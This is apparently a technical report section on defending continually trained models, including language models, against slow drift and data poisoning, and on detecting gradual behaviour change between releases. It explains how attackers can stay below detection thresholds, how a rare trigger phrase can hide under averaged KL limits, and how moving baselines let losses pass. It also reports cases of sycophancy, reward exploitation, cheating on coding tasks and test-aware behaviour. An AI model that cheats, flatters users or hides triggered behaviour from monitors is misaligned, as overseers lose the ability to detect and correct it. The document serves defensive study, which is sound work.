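$$x = \frac{\mu x^* + \lambda a - b}{\mu+\lambda}$$

If the anchor is at the best value, the model ends up *b*/(μ + λ) away from it instead of *b*/μ. For *b* = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the distance in the nearly flat bowl (μ = 0.01) falls from 30 to 2.7. In a completely flat direction, where nothing limited the drift before, the model now settles 3 away from the anchor.

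An attacker who pushes twice as hard still moves the model twice as far, so the penalty bounds the drift only if the push is also limited. If the server clips gradients at *C* and attackers make up a share δ of contributors, their combined push is at most about δ*C*, which moves the model at most δ*C*/λ.

The penalty limits legitimate learning by exactly the same factor, because the formula has no term that distinguishes a new habit from an attack. If people's habits change and the best value moves, the model moves only μ/(μ + λ) of that distance. In the nearly flat bowl that is 9%, the same fraction that reduced 30 to 2.7.

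Both effects require a fixed anchor. If the anchor follows the model, it catches up once the model stops moving, the penalty disappears, and the model settles at *b*/μ, as it would without an anchor. In a flat direction, the model never stops moving. With a step size of 0.1 and the other numbers as above, a running-average anchor with γ = 0.01 only halves the drift speed, so the model moves by about 150 in 10,000 rounds instead of 300.

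### Elastic weight consolidation

The same penalty on every parameter is wasteful if only some of them matter for what the model already knows. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to a parameter according to how important it was for earlier tasks. It comes from continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks and usually has no access to the data from the old ones. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, give an equivalent formula for linear regression. In simplified form, the penalty is

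$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j h_j\,(w_j-a_j)^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad h_j=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{W}+\sum_i x_{ij}^2\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of examples in the new task, *x*ᵢⱼ is the value of input feature *j* in earlier example *i*, and *W* is an upper limit on the squared size of the true parameters. A parameter gets a large weight if its feature was often large in earlier data. The full formula replaces these separate weights with a matrix that also accounts for features that occur together.

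In linear regression, the average squared value of a feature is also the curvature of the loss, so *h* is about 9μ after nine earlier tasks of the same size and kind, if we ignore the small term σ²/*W*. The next table shows where a push of 0.3 leaves the model if the anchor is fixed at the best value.

| Direction | No anchor | Equal penalty (λ = 0.1) | EWC (*h* = 9μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep (μ = 1) | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
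| Nearly flat (μ = 0.01) | 30 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Flat (μ = 0) | No limit | 3 | No limit |

EWC reduces the distance tenfold wherever there is curvature, but it gives almost no protection in the flat directions, where a slow push can move the model furthest. This suits EWC's original purpose, since a model can change in those directions without forgetting anything. But the gap makes EWC a poor defence against attacks like Neurotoxin, which target parameters that benign data barely affect.

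### Attacks on anchored learners

Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, showed that an attacker can make a model trained with EWC forget one chosen task. Their model learned five tasks in turn, each using the MNIST digits with the pixels rearranged differently. The attacker altered only the training images for the fifth task.

A small neural network generated the alterations. To train it, the attacker simulated how the victim would learn from the altered images, then adjusted them to raise the error on the chosen old task. An extra term kept the victim's answers on the other old tasks close to what they had been. Accuracy on those tasks fell by about 7 percentage points on average without this term, and 2 points with it.

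The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without EWC, no attack | 80.6 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
| EWC, no attack | 90.3 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| EWC, random noise | 86.6 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 96.9 | 96.2 |
| EWC, attack on task 1 | 60.1 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| EWC, attack on task 2 | 90.5 | 56.3 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 96.2 |

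Under attack, the model with EWC was much less accurate on task 1 than an unprotected model that had not been attacked. Accuracy on the new task fell by less than one point, so a developer who tested only that task would have noticed nothing. Synaptic Intelligence, which also protects important parameters, did no better, with accuracy on task 1 falling from 91% to 52%.

The attacker had access to a lot, including the trained model and the data for all five tasks. The results were also much less clear when the tasks were different pairs of digits, partly because the models forgot a lot even without an attack.

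Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied an attacker with much less access, who saw only one task's data and could not access the model. The attacker applied standard corruptions, such as blur, to that task's images. They tested EWC, which penalises changes in the model's parameters, and Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in its outputs. The corrupted task reduced accuracy on both earlier and later tasks. When they trained a model on all the classes at once, the same corruption did not affect the other classes.

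One proposed defence saves the model before each task, tests for poisoning after training on it, and restores the saved version if it finds any. The test measures how much the network's internal activations changed and compares this with the change during an early task assumed to be clean. This may catch a badly corrupted task. But every accepted task produces the next checkpoint, so an attacker who stays just below the test's threshold can shift the checkpoint a little further with each task.

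### When no defence can succeed

Hu and Duan studied how much poisoning a learner of this kind can resist in principle. In their model, training on each new task penalizes distance from the previous version of the model, and the defender chooses the strength of the penalty. They asked whether the model's error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows. The answer depends on how often the attacker poisons tasks, how large the attacker's changes are, and whether those changes are shifted, meaning their average is not zero.

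| How often | Size | Shifted? | Can a defence guarantee convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of tasks | Bounded | Yes | No |
| A fixed share of tasks | Unbounded | Either | No |
| A fixed number of tasks | Unbounded | Either | Yes |
| A fixed share of tasks | Bounded | No | Yes |

Slow drift belongs in the first row. The proof uses a model with one parameter, whose true value is *w*\*. Each task supplies one noisy measurement, to which the attacker always adds Δ. The penalty makes each new model a weighted average of the previous one, with weight *c*ₜ, and the new measurement, with weight 1 − *c*ₜ. After *T* tasks, the average error is

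$$m_T = \Delta + (m_0-\Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}c_t$$

where *m*₀ is the error at the start. If the product shrinks to zero, the model forgets its starting error and ends up off by Δ. If the product doesn't shrink to zero, some of the starting error stays for ever, even without an attack. With *c* = 0.99, the model has moved 63% of the way to Δ after 100 tasks and practically all the way after 1,000.

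The weighting equivalent to EWC increases the penalty with every task, so the model in this example is roughly the average of all the measurements so far. An attacker who starts after 1,000 clean tasks needs 1,000 more to shift the model by half of Δ, or 9,000 more to shift it by nine tenths. The growing penalty delays legitimate change as much as it delays the attack.

Even with a fixed anchor of radius *R*, the server can't distinguish this attack from honest data whose true value is *w*\* + Δ, as in the earlier pairs of look-alike worlds. The anchor does limit the error if the developer has good reason to believe that the true value lies within *R* of it. The evidence for this has to come from outside the data stream.

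The second row holds because averaging *T* independent measurements divides their variance by at most *T*. If the attacker can add noise whose variance grows in proportion to *T*, the variance of the average doesn't shrink toward zero as *T* increases.

### Defences for rare and for bounded attacks

To defend against rare attacks of any size, Hu and Duan propose rejecting poisoned tasks by looking for unusually large changes to the model. But an honest task may also cause a large change by correcting damage from an earlier poisoned one. Their task-to-task verification therefore combines the last two updates in a way that cancels the effect of everything before them. If the resulting score is much higher than its recent average, the server discards both updates and returns to the model from before them.

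In linear regression with poisoned labels, the guaranteed error is of the order of

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

where *K* is the number of poisoned tasks and ε is the permitted chance of a false alarm. With a fixed *K*, the error shrinks as clean tasks accumulate, but twice as many poisoned tasks need four times as many tasks in total to reach the same bound. If the attacker poisons a constant share of tasks, *K*² grows faster than *T* and the bound is useless.

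In two image experiments, Hu and Duan poisoned ten of 100 tasks, and the defence identified every attack. The first experiment trained only the last layer of a pretrained network on CIFAR-100, and accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. But the attacks changed accuracy little even without the defence, so accuracy alone would have been a poor way to detect them.

These attacks were large enough to produce clear peaks in the score, which a slow attacker would avoid. The general version of the theoretical threshold also grows with √(*T*/ε), which is 1,000 for 10,000 tasks and a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the score can rise a lot without triggering an alarm. The threshold is much tighter if extreme values of the honest noise are rare enough. The method also stores about 3*p*² numbers for a model with *p* parameters, or three trillion for a million parameters, unless the developer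 uses an approximation.

The other defence deals with frequent, bounded noise that averages to zero. Such noise does the most damage when it targets features that are weakly represented in the data, because the model's estimates are least certain there. Hu and Duan treat the choice of penalty as a game between attacker and defender, and adjust the penalty to protect these features. In a special case where the data keep the same structure, the method reduces the attacker's contribution to the error, but that contribution still shrinks only in proportion to 1/*T*. In tests on CIFAR-100, the method also converged faster and lost less accuracy than EWC alone. But noise that averages to zero cannot push the model steadily in one direction, so this defence has little bearing on slow drift.

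iCaRL, a method that trains on stored old examples along with new ones, resisted the rare shifted attacks better than plain EWC but did significantly worse under frequent noise.

### Penalties on changes in output

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in what the model writes instead of changes in its parameters. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x*:

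$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_a)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_a(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the current model and πₐ the anchor. The KL divergence is in nats, units based on the natural logarithm, and is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. In reinforcement learning, training maximises the average reward *r* minus λ times this divergence. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual way to stop a model from forgetting earlier knowledge or exploiting flaws in the reward.

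The resting point has a simple form. For each prompt, the best possible model under this penalty satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_a(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

If attackers raise the reward for one answer by a constant 0.3 and λ is 0.1, the odds of that answer rise by a factor of *e*³, or about 20, and then stop rising. An answer that has a 1% probability under the anchor settles at 17%, and one that has a one-in-a-million probability settles at 20 in a million.

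Each time the developer lets the model settle and then makes it the new anchor, the odds rise by another factor of 20. The answer that started at one in a million reaches a probability of 14% with the fourth anchor and 77% with the fifth.

Developers may also monitor the KL divergence averaged over many prompts and set a limit on it, but an average can hide a large change in a rare case. Suppose the limit is 0.01 nats, and a trigger phrase appears in one prompt out of 10,000. If the model behaves exactly like the anchor on all other prompts, it can differ by 100 nats on prompts with the trigger. Always giving a particular 20-token answer would require a divergence of only about 92 nats, even if the anchor gave each token a probability of just 1%.

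A limit on the largest divergence for any single prompt would close this gap, but only for the prompts that the developer tests. A random sample of 100 prompts has about a 1% chance of including the trigger. The penalty in the training formula is better here because it applies to every prompt on which the model earns a reward, including rare ones. It still permits large changes if rewards vary widely compared with λ. With λ = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by about 22,000.

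The order of the two models in the KL divergence also matters. KL(π ‖ πₐ) rises sharply when the new model gives answers that the anchor would almost never give. The reverse, KL(πₐ ‖ π), rises mainly when the new model becomes less likely to give the anchor's usual answers. If the new model gives a forbidden answer half the time and otherwise behaves like the anchor, the reverse divergence is only about 0.7 nats, however unlikely that answer was under the anchor.

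### Evidence from language models

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, observed that all existing methods, including the KL penalty, fail if training continues for long enough, so developers stop early. A continually trained model has no such end point. Their alternative resets the model at intervals to a running average of its recent versions. They then restart the average from the initial model, because they expected the average to drift slowly too.

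In one test, a model translated French into German by way of English, and training rewarded only the German. The quality of the English, on a standard score called BLEU, showed how far the model had drifted:

| Method | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| English part of the model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

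A larger test used LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, trained to answer technical questions. The initial model solved 11.0% of a set of programming problems on the first try. After training with only a KL penalty, this fell to 7.8%, while a model trained with both the KL penalty and Elastic Reset still solved 11.0% and earned a slightly higher reward.

These results don't guarantee protection against a persistent push. In the translation test, the first reset came after 23,000 steps, and the published formula reduces the initial model's weight in the average by 1% per step. By then this weight would be practically zero, so the reset would return the model to roughly where it had been about a hundred steps earlier. Averaging evidently undid a lot of the ordinary drift, but the formula doesn't pull the model back to the start. The method was also sensitive to the timing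 of the resets, which Noukhovitch and colleagues chose by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

Ramé and colleagues deliberately used a moving anchor when they trained Google's Gemma 7B to hold better conversations. Without a penalty, the model's KL divergence from its starting point reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, largely because it had learned to exploit the reward. A fixed anchor with λ = 0.1 prevented this, but the reward soon stopped improving. With a running average as the anchor, the reward kept rising because the anchor gradually moved away from the starting model. They consider this movement an advantage, and it may well be one for a training run that ends after 9,000 steps, but in a model that never stops training it lets drift continue.

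They also repeated the whole process five times, each time moving the finished model back towards that repetition's starting point and keeping 30% of the change. If every repetition pushed the model a distance *d* in the same direction, the model would move 0.3*d* further from the original each time, without limit. Moving it back towards the original model instead would limit the total distance to about 0.43*d*.

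More recently, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) examined whether KL divergence is the right thing to limit. In *RL's Razor*, they found that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers tends to find solutions with a small divergence, and they offer this as the reason it forgets less than training on given answers.

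*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and lost performance on other tasks across its models, methods and datasets. Differences in divergence therefore accounted for only about 27% of the variation in lost performance. Among some methods, a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. KL divergence is a rough guide to how much a model has lost, so limiting it doesn't guarantee a limit on harm.

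An anchoring penalty can also prevent harmful behaviour from spreading, but it protects a continually trained model only while it stays in force. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, to behave badly in unrelated situations. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty suppresses this but that the protection is fragile, citing a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which the bad behaviour spread after minimal further training without the penalty. This matches the one-parameter bowl, where the model moves from *b*/(μ + λ) to *b*/μ once the developer removes the penalty and the push continues.

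### What a fixed anchor costs

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* also found that the KL penalty significantly inhibited learning of harmless tasks that required outputs the model had initially given low probability. The formula for the resting point shows why. A keyboard or code editor constantly has to learn new names, and if a new name has a probability of one in a million under the anchor, raising it to 50% takes a reward advantage of about 1.4 at λ = 0.1.

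A hard limit on distance from the checkpoint restricts legitimate learning as well as attacks. If legitimate learning steadily moves the model 0.05 further from the checkpoint each round, the model reaches a radius of 50 after 1,000 rounds, or about ten days at 100 rounds a day. After that, it can learn something new only by giving up something else. A larger radius delays this point but also lets an attacker move the model further.

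The developer will eventually have to replace the anchor as it ages. If the developer replaces it once a month in such a system, the model can move at most 600 in a year, compared with 36,500 under clipping alone. But this limit applies only if honest learning fits within 50 a month, and it rises by 600 every year.

The developer can avoid this growth by training each new anchor on data that people have checked, without starting from the live model. Drift in the live model then doesn't pass into the anchor. This requires a full training run each time and enough trustworthy data, and the new anchor may lack things the live model learned from its users.

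Making the live model the new anchor takes fewer resources, but its safety depends on testing the model's behaviour against a baseline that doesn't change with the model. If each candidate only has to resemble the previous anchor, an attacker who changes the model slowly can pass every comparison.

Anchoring also preserves the checkpoint's faults. Suppose the anchor gives a harmful answer 90% of the time, and the developer lowers the reward for that answer by 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the trained model's probability of giving it falls to 31% and stays there. If the anchor contains an undiscovered backdoor, the penalty counteracts any training that might have weakened it, much as continual-learning methods did in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. The developer therefore needs an anchor from before the attack began, which may be hard to identify if the attack was slow.

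## How can gradual changes in behaviour be noticed between releases?

An anchor limits how far a model can move, but a small change can still do a lot of harm. Brief fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples) can undo part of a language model's safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi and colleagues, reported that this happens even when the examples are harmless, though less than with harmful ones. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same after training a Llama 2 and a Mistral model on maths problems, sentiment labels or code.

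Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such losses add up over several updates. They trained two open models on three harmless tasks in turn: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. After each task, they sent the model 240 harmful requests and counted how many it complied with. These are the averages over all six possible orders of the tasks:

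| Model | Before | After one task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |

Llama and Mistral both ended up less safe than they started in every task order, but the decline was uneven. More than half of Llama's decline came with the first task, and its final rate ranged from 20% to 52% depending on the order. In one order, Mistral's rate fell from 73% to 58% after the last task.

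*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a similar decline in a Llama 2 model trained on medicine, law and code in turn. The model's safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Each update used 5,000 examples, so it was much larger than one round of training for a continually trained model.

### Why distance is a poor guide to behaviour

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried two ways of protecting safety, both using 500 extra prompts. One trained the model on good answers to these prompts, and the other trained it to keep its outputs on them close to the original model's. They then measured how far the model's "refusal direction" had turned. The refusal direction is the average difference between the network's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives Mistral's results, averaged over three orders. The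 last column covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Similarity to original direction | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Three tasks only | 0.74 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Tasks and good answers | 0.72 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and original outputs | 0.98 | 46.7% | 18.1% |

The second and third models differed from the original by almost the same amount, yet one complied with 70% of harmful requests and the other with 1%. The model closest to the original had kept most of the original's faults. Scores on the three tasks didn't reveal these changes either, since Mistral's code score stayed between 53 and 54 under all the training methods.

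Distance between parameters has the same weakness, because it leaves out direction. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that safety loss during harmless fine-tuning was associated with growing drift in particular "danger directions" in the parameters. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal in the model's outputs or activations that reliably predicted which items a new version would get wrong. The developer therefore has to test behaviour directly and decide which earlier version to compare the new one with.

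### A baseline that moves with the model

Suppose a developer releases a new version if it scores at most 1 point below the previous one. After 20 releases, a model that began at 90% can have fallen to 70%, although every release passed. Guo, Wu and Yiu avoid this by comparing each version's refusal rate with the original model's, and retraining on safety examples if it has fallen by more than 5%. If they compared each version with the previous one instead, the refusal rate could halve in 14 updates without triggering retraining.

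Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A company can often win approval for a new drug by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next, treatment can gradually get worse.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk in diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, which couldn't change afterwards, and was considering automatic rules for approving updates. Their simulated software had two scores, sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). They called an update acceptable if neither score fell by more than 5 points and at least one improved. They compared six policies:

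- Fixed keeps the first version for ever.
- Blind approves everything.
- Reset tests each update against the latest approved version.
- Baseline tests each update against the first version.
- BAC tests each update against every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR does the same, but tolerates more mistakes if the software keeps improving.

In one simulation, each proposed update made one score 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the score that got worse alternated from one update to the next. In another, the proposed updates improved for 15 periods, then switched between worsening and improving every ten periods. The table gives the final sensitivity and the number of versions approved, including the first.

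| Policy | Steady decline: sensitivity | Versions | Rise and fall: sensitivity | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 1 | 69.7% | 1 |
| Blind | – | – | 71.1% | 99 |
| Reset | 71.5% | 9.9 | 80.1% | 3.7 |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 2.2 | 74.9% | 43.4 |
| BAC | 77.8% | 2.0 | 79.9% | 2.9 |
| BABR | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% | 2.9 |

(Feng and colleagues left Blind out of the first simulation because its software always became useless.)

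Reset let the software lose 7 points in the first simulation. Baseline prevented that but did badly in the second simulation, because software that had improved could lose most of the gain and still pass a comparison with the first version. BAC limits both kinds of loss. If its tests reach the right answers, neither score can fall more than 5 points below the best that any approved version has achieved.

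This caution delays good updates. When the developer simply retrained on a growing dataset, sensitivity averaged 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% under Blind over the whole period, although both ended at about 95%.

BAC also depends on the patients staying much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, some updates looked better when tested but turned out worse later. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original version would have reached 77%. A keyboard or code editor would face the same problem as its users' habits change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

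### How small a loss can a test detect?

Suppose a developer tests each version on 2,000 new prompts, and about 90% of the answers pass. If *p* is the pass rate and *N* the number of prompts, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times0.9\times0.1}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.0095$$

or 0.95 percentage points. A loss of 0.3 points per release is only a third of a standard error, so it disappears in the noise. After ten releases, the total loss is 3 points, or about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The developer sees it only by comparing the tenth release with the starting version.

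Fitting a straight line to all 11 scores gives a clearer answer than comparing only the first and last versions. The estimated trend would have a standard error of about 0.06 points per release, so a trend of 0.3 points per release would be nearly five standard errors from zero.

Real releases vary for other reasons too. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared neighbouring generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Across 40 comparisons, scores rose or fell by 8 points on average, more than the estimated chance variation of about 2.2 points. Nearly half the changes were for the worse. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested eight releases and found that attacks succeeded more often on newer GPT and Claude models but less often on newer Pixtral and Qwen models.

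Ordinary changes between releases can hide a slow trend. If they make each release's true score vary by 2 points around the trend, a fitted line needs about 17 releases to detect a loss of 0.3 points per release at three standard errors, compared with eight without this variation. Testing with more prompts would hardly help, because most of the variation would come from differences between releases.

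A developer comparing two versions can reduce the noise by giving both the same prompts. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test (1947), which ignores every prompt on which the versions agree. If neither version is better, each should do better on about half of the remaining prompts.

Suppose the new version fails 60 prompts that the old one passed, and passes 40 that the old one failed. It has lost 1 point overall. Treated as two separate samples, the scores differ by about one standard error, which is unremarkable. But if the versions were equally good, a split at least as bad as 60 to 40 would occur less than 3% of the time. The standard error is now approximately

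$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{N}}$$

where *q* is the share of prompts on which the versions disagree. At 5% disagreement it is 0.5 points, about half the earlier figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.3 points in one release, the developer needs about 34,000 shared prompts, or 124,000 separate ones for each version. For the 3-point loss after ten releases, about 700 shared prompts are enough, even if disagreement has risen to 10%.

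Kübler and colleagues used this method to check models whose developers had reduced their numerical precision to save computing power. With about 20,000 questions, they detected a drop of 0.3 points. They also found that when an unchanged model was run again, or on different hardware, 1.3 to 2.8% of its answers switched between right and wrong. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed something, but chance could also explain the failure.

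Kübler and colleagues recommend saving time by dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change, which removed almost half of one large test. This makes sense for detecting small numerical errors but is riskier for detecting slow drift, because a persistent push may change answers over the next hundred releases that never vary today.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

A test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 20 harmless releases. Developers who produce a version every five hours, as Cursor has done with Composer, would get about 88 false alarms a year and would soon stop taking them seriously.

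The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted risk of a false alarm among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, each of about 1,750 tests can have a risk of only 0.003%. This raises the alarm threshold from 1.6 to 4.0 standard errors, which is a measured loss of 3.8 points with 2,000 separate prompts per version. If the developer compares versions with the fixed baseline only once a month, the threshold can be 2.5 points. Waiting also gives a slow loss time to grow, which makes it easier to detect, but every version still needs a quick check for sudden failures.

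BAC limits a different error, approving a bad update. In the simulations, Feng and colleagues allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 periods. Each new proposal uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the proposal's tests leave the window. Without a window, the allowance would eventually run out, and the policy could approve almost nothing.

Comparing an update with every earlier version doesn't use any extra allowance for wrong approvals, because the policy makes the comparisons in order, starting with the oldest version, and stops at the first failure. A bad update can be approved only if it passes the comparison with the first version it can't acceptably replace, so the chance of a wrong approval is no higher than the chance of passing that comparison.

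The two kinds of test also lead to different decisions when the evidence is weak. McNemar's test flags an update only when there is strong evidence of harm, so a developer who releases every update it doesn't flag will release some that make the model slightly worse. Feng and colleagues require strong evidence that an update is acceptable, so an uncertain result blocks it.

This stricter requirement needs precise tests. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that a new version has lost less than 1 point. If each version is tested on a separate sample of 2,000 prompts, the new version has to score about 0.6 points higher than the old one to pass, and an equally good version would pass only 28% of the time. If both versions are tested on the same 2,000 prompts and their results differ on 2% of them, an equally good version would pass 94% of the time.

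### What an overall score can hide

An average test score can hide harm to a small group, as the average loss did in the earlier example of ten unusual contributors. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a model can meet a limit on average safety loss during fine-tuning and still get worse on a substantial share of prompts. Scoring each subject separately reveals such declines, but each subject then needs enough prompts of its own, and each extra test can give a false alarm.

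Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that an overall score can miss changes in particular behaviours. In a preliminary run, he trained models on harmful medical advice and measured seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score didn't move, although the models clearly shifted in seeking extra resources and in accepting human control. He then wrote new questions for these two behaviours, so that the main results wouldn't depend on questions he had picked because they showed a change.

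Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. He then trained models on known shares of harmful advice to see how small a change the test could detect. When the test found no change, he reported how large a change it could have missed. He asked each question in six wordings but counted the six as one when estimating the error. By the same reasoning, 2,000 prompts made by wording 200 questions ten ways can give results as imprecise as 200 prompts would.

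One of the two models Kaplan tested reasons step by step before answering. With reasoning on, it behaved as if it had seen only correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters, and the change appeared at 90%. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A release test that uses only the default setting could therefore miss a change that appears when someone switches off reasoning to save money. Kaplan tested only two small models. Any such measurement could also mislead if a model detects the test and behaves differently.

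He also argues that an imperfect AI judge can still detect drift, because its errors largely cancel if it makes the same ones for both versions. A developer who replaces the judge should therefore have the new judge mark the old version's answers again. Otherwise, a change in the judge could look like a change in the model, or conceal one.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering instead of refusing. It shows developers which requests to inspect without requiring any judgement of quality, but it misses cases where the model still answers and the answer is worse. Because it compares only consecutive versions, it also has the moving-baseline problem.

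### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This single release combined several changes and involved no attacker.

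OpenAI meant the changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

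Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, hands-on trials by experts, and a comparison of the old and new models with a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

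By Sunday 27 April, two days of monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

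The episode is weak evidence about slow drift because the change was large enough for people to notice within days. If the same change had been spread over 50 releases, each version would have felt much like the last. The episode does show that changes that pass tests separately can do harm when combined, and that a better baseline wouldn't have helped without a test of the relevant behaviour. User approval was also a poor check, because the update had trained the model partly on it. Cursor's Tab model has a similar weakness, since its reward depends on whether users accept its suggestions.

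### Keeping tests and old versions useful

A fixed set of test prompts lets developers compare versions over time, but it becomes less representative as users' needs change. For example, a keyboard test from last year contains none of this year's new names. *RADE* therefore recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. To interpret the results on the fresh set, the developer should also run the baseline version on it. If both versions score lower than before, the new prompts are probably harder. If only the current version scores lower, the model has probably got worse.

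Test prompts can also leak into training, directly or through copies that users submit, and the score then partly measures memory. Information leaks more subtly when the developer uses the test to choose between candidate models. If ten candidates are equally good and any two disagree on 5% of the 2,000 prompts, the highest scorer will look about half a point better than it is, which is enough to hide a real loss of 0.3 points. Feng and colleagues avoid this bias by judging each update only on data collected after the developer proposed it. A developer of language models could keep some prompts for occasional comparisons with the baseline and never use them to choose a model.

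Safety training on prompts that resemble the test can also hide misbehaviour. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model had learned to cheat on coding tasks and become misaligned more generally. After further safety training on chat prompts, it looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

Developers can use old versions of a model to trace gradual changes, as well as for rollback. When someone discovers a new kind of problem, the developer can write a test for it and run it on every saved version. A sycophancy test written in May 2025 could show whether earlier updates had already made the model more sycophantic. Old test results can't show this if the earlier tests didn't measure sycophancy, so the developer needs to save each version's parameters and settings, and a record of the data that went into it.

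If one update caused the problem, the developer can find that update by testing the middle version and repeating the search in the half that contains the change. This takes about 11 tests for 1,750 versions. A slow decline has no single update to find, so the developer has to decide how much loss to accept and return to the last version within that limit. The further back the developer goes, the more useful learning they discard. Retraining that version on the same contributions would also bring the drift back unless the developer removes its source.

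### Change control plans for medical devices

US medical regulation already has a procedure for models that change after approval. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025.

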